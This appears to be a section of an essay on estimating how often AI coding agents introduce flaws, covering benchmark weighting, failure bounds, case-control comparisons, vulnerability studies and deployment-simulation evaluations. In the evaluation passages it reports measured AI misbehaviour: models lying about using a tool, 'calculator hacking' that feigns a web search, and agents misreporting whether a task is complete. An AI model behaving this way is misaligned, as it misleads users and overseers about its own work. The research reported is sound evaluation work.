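The weights given to tasks can also change which system looks better. *SQBench* (Sun, 2026) tested 27 AI configurations on 220 workplace tasks in three groups: basic skills, multistep work and tasks from particular industries. The top configuration, Kimi K3, scores 60.5% if the groups count for 20%, 60% and 20%, and 54.5% if every task counts equally. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, at its high setting, beats Qwen3.7-Plus by 47.1% to 45.3% with the group weights but loses by 37.3% to 40.9% when every task counts equally. The 60% weight reflects the test's design, so a company with different work should calculate its own weights.

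Reweighting works only if the tasks within each type are typical of what the agent will face. In the example, the published access-control mistakes have to resemble the ones the company's developers would make. Reweighting also can't account for types of task missing from the test, which includes none of the 9,960 changes that developers would make safely.

### Bounds on what nobody sampled

Even without data on those 9,960 changes, the company can calculate the best and worst cases. If the test covers a share *s* of the work and the failure rate on that share is *r*, then:

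*s* × *r* ≤ overall failure rate ≤ (*s* × *r*) + (1 − *s*)

The lower limit assumes that the agent never fails on the rest of the work, and the upper limit assumes that it always does. Here *s* is 0.4% and *r* is 30%, so the overall rate lies between 0.12% and 99.72%, and the agent would introduce between 12 and 9,972 flaws. These bounds are correct but almost useless, because the test provides so little information about the rate in ordinary use.

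A small random sample greatly narrows the range of flaws the agent might introduce. Suppose the company picks 300 past changes that its developers completed safely, has the agent redo them, and finds no flaws after a careful check. The agent's failure rate on such changes is then probably below 1%, which reduces the upper limit from 9,972 flaws to about 112.

SWE-chat applies this kind of reasoning to sessions missing from its data. An AI grader gave the recorded sessions an average success rating of 73.2 out of 100, but sessions in which users gave up and discarded everything may not have been recorded. If those made up 20% of all sessions and would each have scored zero, the average across all sessions would be 58.6. Readers who find 20% implausible can substitute another number.

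### Matched controls

The company may also want to know whether agents introduce more flaws than its developers do. It can find out with a case-control study, a method medical researchers use for rare diseases. They take people with the disease (the cases) and people without it (the controls), and compare the share of each group that was exposed to a suspected cause. For code, the cases are commits that introduced flaws the company has already discovered, the controls are sound commits, and the suspected cause is that an agent wrote the commit.

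Suppose the company knows of 480 flawed commits. It draws 480 sound ones at random and looks up who wrote each.

| | Flawed commits | Sound commits |
|---|---|---|
| Written by an agent | 160 | 96 |
| Written by a developer | 320 | 384 |

The result is an odds ratio:

odds ratio = (160 ÷ 320) ÷ (96 ÷ 384) = 0.5 ÷ 0.25 = 2

The flawed commits include one by an agent for every two by developers, and the sound commits include one by an agent for every four by developers. The odds that a commit is flawed are therefore twice as high if an agent wrote it. When flaws are rare, the agents' flaw rate is also about twice the developers'.

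The table doesn't give either rate. Of its 256 commits by agents, 160 (62.5%) are flawed, but that percentage depends on the company having chosen one sound commit for every flawed one. If it had chosen four sound commits for every flawed one, the table would show 160 flawed commits out of 544, or 29%. The odds ratio would still be 2, because the extra sound commits would be divided between agents and developers in the same proportion.

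To turn the ratio into rates, the company also needs the share of all its commits that are flawed. Suppose this is 0.48%. Judging by the sound commits, agents write about a fifth of the code changes. If the developers' flaw rate is *d*, then (80% × *d*) + (20% × 2*d*) = 0.48%, so *d* is 0.4% and the agents' rate is 0.8%. On next year's 10,000 changes, an agent would introduce about 80 flaws and developers would introduce about 40, although the agent would repeat only 12 of the developers' mistakes.

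A fair comparison must also account for differences in the work. According to *Agent or Human?* (2026), commits made with agents tend to be larger than human ones and often involve new features or bug fixes. Researchers can match each flawed commit with a sound one of similar size from the same project and period. They then divide the number of pairs in which an agent wrote only the flawed commit by the number in which an agent wrote only the sound one. Pairs in which both commits have the same kind of author don't affect the result.

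Matching can't correct for uneven scrutiny. If reviewers look harder at agents' code, they will find more of its flaws, and the odds ratio will rise even if agents are no worse.

Test makers can add controls to a failure-conditioned task set, as Guo and colleagues did when they compared bug-prone lines with ordinary ones. Based on their results, GPT-4's odds of not writing exactly the right line were about three times as high where a developer had made a mistake. That ratio helps show whether human failures are a useful guide to AI failures, but we would need to know how common bug-prone lines are to turn it into an overall error rate.

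### Vulnerabilities in AI-written code

Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, collected 7,703 GitHub files credited to an AI tool and found at least one known type of weakness in about 12% of them. ChatGPT wrote more than 90% of the files, so the figure mostly describes code that people pasted in from a chatbot. Another tool from 2025 or 2026 could do much better or worse. Of the files collected, 39% involved documentation. If the 12% is a share of all the files, and none of the documentation files had a weakness, the share among the remaining files would be about 20%.

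Most people don't credit the AI tool they used, so other researchers try to recognize AI code by its style. In *AI Code in the Wild*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) combined five existing detectors and applied the combination to the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects and to more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVE entries. They attribute more than 75% of the vulnerabilities to people. However, the combined detector was right only 72% of the time on test data, and its error rates imply that it labels about 29% of human-written files as AI-written. In the real projects, it labeled 25% of Java files and 45% of TypeScript files as AI-written. Its labels are weak evidence about who introduced a vulnerability, because it could report 29% for a project with no AI code.

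A third approach is to trace published vulnerabilities back to AI tools. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* scanned 46,831 security advisories and listed 78 such CVE entries from May 2025 to late March 2026. The count rose from six in January to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, told The Register in *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* that the team could not detect AI involvement in the other cases, and estimated that the real number was five to ten times higher. The 0.2% of advisories linked to AI (78 of 46,831) should therefore not be read as the share of vulnerabilities that AI causes.

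The rise also doesn't show that AI code is getting less secure. Developers may have used agents more, or left clearer traces of using them. Calculating a flaw rate requires knowing how much code AI wrote, and counts vary widely with the method. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) found 850,157 commits by the agent Claude Code in public projects up to October 2025. A search for the agent's own account, the method behind most studies of adoption, would have found 28,154 of them, or 3.3%. A researcher who used every available clue to trace flaws to the agent but counted commits only by account would overstate the flaw rate about thirtyfold.

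SWE-chat's warning rates are based on the best data about authorship, because a tool records who wrote each line when the developer commits it. But the rates cover only developers who chose to publish their sessions, and about 16% of the sessions come from the repository of the company that makes the tool.

None of these studies establishes what share of AI-written changes contain a vulnerability. They count files, warnings or published entries, and each figure depends heavily on how the researchers found the code.

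### Evaluations drawn from real use

Before releasing a model, AI developers can estimate how often it will misbehave in ordinary use, because they have records of what people asked the previous one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes OpenAI's method. OpenAI chooses real ChatGPT conversations at random, cuts each one off after a user message, and has the new model write the next reply. An AI grader then checks the reply for known kinds of misbehavior, such as lying about using a tool. Since the conversations are a random sample of recent use, the share of bad replies is a direct forecast of the rate after release.

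The researchers compared this with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts," real requests that had previously led models to misbehave. These form a failure-conditioned task set built from earlier models' failures rather than people's. In 13 comparable cases where the rate of a misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the random sample correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12, and Challenging Prompts did in seven. This is evidence that a set of past failures can be a poor guide to changes in ordinary use, although 13 cases are few.

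Predicting the rates themselves was harder. Across three releases, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming no change from the previous model. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking," in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic and behaves as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

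Outsiders can't see private conversations, but they can use public ones. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) made forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, and reported that they were off by a factor of about three on average. The errors were roughly 37 times larger for misbehavior in agents' work, such as misreporting whether a task is complete, so old chats are a doubtful basis for judging coding agents. Sessions like those in SWE-chat would be closer to the target population, and other researchers have already turned some of them into tests.

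A random sample has a weakness of its own, which is that it rarely includes rare events. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give a formula for the chance that a behavior occurs at least once in *n* queries, where *p*ᵢ is the chance that query *i* produces it:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

If each query has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing the behavior, a test with 1,000 queries has about a 1% chance of revealing it. Over a million queries in deployment, the behavior is almost certain to occur at least once.

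Jones and colleagues use a small test to forecast the highest *p* among a much larger number of queries. They first estimate *p* for each query in the test, for example by having the model answer it many times. They then take the ten queries with the highest values, fit a line that describes how the highest value grows with the number of queries, and extend that line to the larger number. When they used 900 queries about dangerous substances to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

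The extrapolation method assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as queries in deployment, but a set of past human failures does not. Extrapolating from such a set would predict what happens with 100 times as many past failures, not with 100 times as much ordinary work.

### From flaws to harm

Most flaws never hurt anyone. Estimating harm requires several more factors:

expected harm = changes × flaw rate × share that reviewers miss × share that cause an incident × average loss

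Suppose reviewers at the company miss half of the agent's flaws, 2% of the missed flaws lead to an incident, and an incident costs $250,000 on average. The expected loss is then $200,000 a year (10,000 × 0.8% × 50% × 2% × $250,000).

A redo task gives partial information about only one of these factors. The number of changes matters just as much because it measures exposure, or how often the system has a chance to cause harm. If agents make programming so cheap that the company makes three times as many changes, the loss triples to $600,000 even if the flaw rate stays the same. Exposure can grow quickly. In SWE-chat, the share of sessions in which an agent wrote nearly all the committed code rose from under 20% to over 50% in about eight months.

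Multiplying averages can also mislead when the factors are related. Suppose half the flaws are trivial and would cost $10,000 per incident, while the other half would cost $490,000. The average is still $250,000. If reviewers catch all the trivial flaws and none of the serious ones, they still miss half, but the expected loss is $392,000. The company should therefore calculate the expected loss separately for each type of flaw.

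Later review can change deployment risk more than a better model would. Wang and colleagues report that flaws introduced by AI last longer and spread to more files where review is shallow, although this finding depends on the same unreliable detector. The breast-screening trial is a better-documented example of how an AI system's benefit depends on what people do with its output.

### Stress tests and representative samples

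Evaluators disagree about whether a safety test has to resemble ordinary use. Bean and colleagues recommend random or stratified sampling, so that the tasks represent the full range a test is meant to cover. On this view, a score on any other selection can't support a general claim about safety, and a developer could make a system look safe or dangerous by choosing the tasks.

Defenders of stress tests reply that ordinary use is mostly harmless, so a random sample wastes effort on it. If one request in 1,000 offers an opportunity for a timing leak, a random sample of 1,000 requests will include about one such opportunity. Williams and colleagues favor realistic samples but accept part of this argument. They note that a simulation of a million conversations is unlikely to include a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million, and they consider traditional tests crucial for such risks.

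Stress tests and representative samples suit different decisions. A stress test suits a team deciding what to fix, or whether one intolerable failure should stop a release, because the team doesn't need to know how often the failure occurs. A representative sample suits decisions that depend on failure rates, such as how many reviewers a company should hire, what price an insurer should set, or whether to replace people with an agent.

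Failing a stress test can be enough to block a release, but passing one is not enough to approve it, because the system may still fail on tasks the test left out. Confusion about this comes mainly from assuming that a pass supports release as strongly as a failure counts against it.

Evaluators can sample risky cases more heavily, then weight the results to correct for the uneven selection. For example, they might draw one in ten security-sensitive requests and one in 1,000 of the others. Williams and colleagues suggest this approach for rare failures. The sample could include past human failures, as long as it also includes ordinary tasks.

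### What a benchmark report should disclose

Readers can tell which decisions a score supports only if they know how the test makers produced it. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examines 26 tests of language models and lists 57 ways such tests can mislead someone making a real decision. The paper rates each problem by multiplying its severity by its likelihood, which starts at 1. For example, letting developers run a test as often as they like has a severity of 0.8. Restricting access reduces the likelihood by 70%, so the risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24. The numbers are expert judgments, and five of the researchers agreed only moderately when they scored the same test separately.

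All 26 tests had at least one kind of significant problem. McGregor and colleagues don't think these problems should be fixed in every test, because some fixes make a test less useful for research. For example, publishing the answers helps researchers improve their models, but it also lets those models learn the answers.

For a test built from human failures, a report should disclose at least the following:

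- the sampling frame, each filter, and the number of cases left after it
- whether tasks that people got right had any chance of selection
- the target population, and any evidence that the tasks resemble it
- results for each type of task, so that readers can apply their own weights
- the number of tasks and attempts, with a margin of error
- how often the reference answers or tests were wrong when experts checked them
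- the dates of the failures and fixes, and how the score treats recalled solutions
- the exact model, agent framework, instructions and internet access
- how other people did on the same tasks, or a statement that nobody tried them
- the strongest of the six claims that the evidence supports
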